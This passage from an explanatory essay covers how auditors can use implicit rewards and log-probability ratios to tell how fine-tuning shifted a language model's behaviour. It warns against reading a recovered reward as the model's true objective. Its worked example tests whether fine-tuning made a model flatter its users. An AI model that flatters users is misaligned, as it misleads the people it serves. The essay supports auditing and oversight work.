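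A survey of 30 published methods for reducing bias found none that reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve reported better results from trained policies, but not the necessary measurements of other features.

### Is the recovered reward the model's objective?

The pessimistic view is that we can learn little about a model's goals from a recovered reward. An implicit reward exists even for Gemma and Llama, so calculating one isn't evidence that a model pursues it. Rewards with the same optimal policy can also lead to different policies if a length limit is added or the discount factor changes. On this view, Bou and colleagues go too far when they say they have recovered a model's "true alignment objective".

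Many audits only need to measure how fine-tuning changed a model's probabilities, which an auditor can do without recovering the training objective. Suppose an auditor suspects that fine-tuning encouraged flattery. The auditor writes a frank and a flattering answer to each of 500 prompts, in several wordings because implicit rewards can misrank paraphrases. If the log ratios of fine-tuned to reference probability are higher by 3 on average for the flattering answers, fine-tuning typically multiplied their odds against the frank answers by e³, or about 20. This result doesn't depend on β, the prompt offsets or how the reward is split between tokens. It holds even if training stopped short of the optimum, since it describes a change in probabilities.

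The differences are enough to answer questions of this kind, but they don't support stronger claims on their own. To conclude that the developers' reward favoured flattery, the auditor also has to know that training came close to the optimum and that the reference is correct. To conclude that the model aims to flatter, the auditor needs evidence of how it behaves in situations unlike the 500 prompts. Even the narrow finding doesn't show how often users will see flattery, since a flattering answer could still be rare after its probability rises twentyfold. To estimate that frequency, the auditor has to look at the probabilities or sample from the model.
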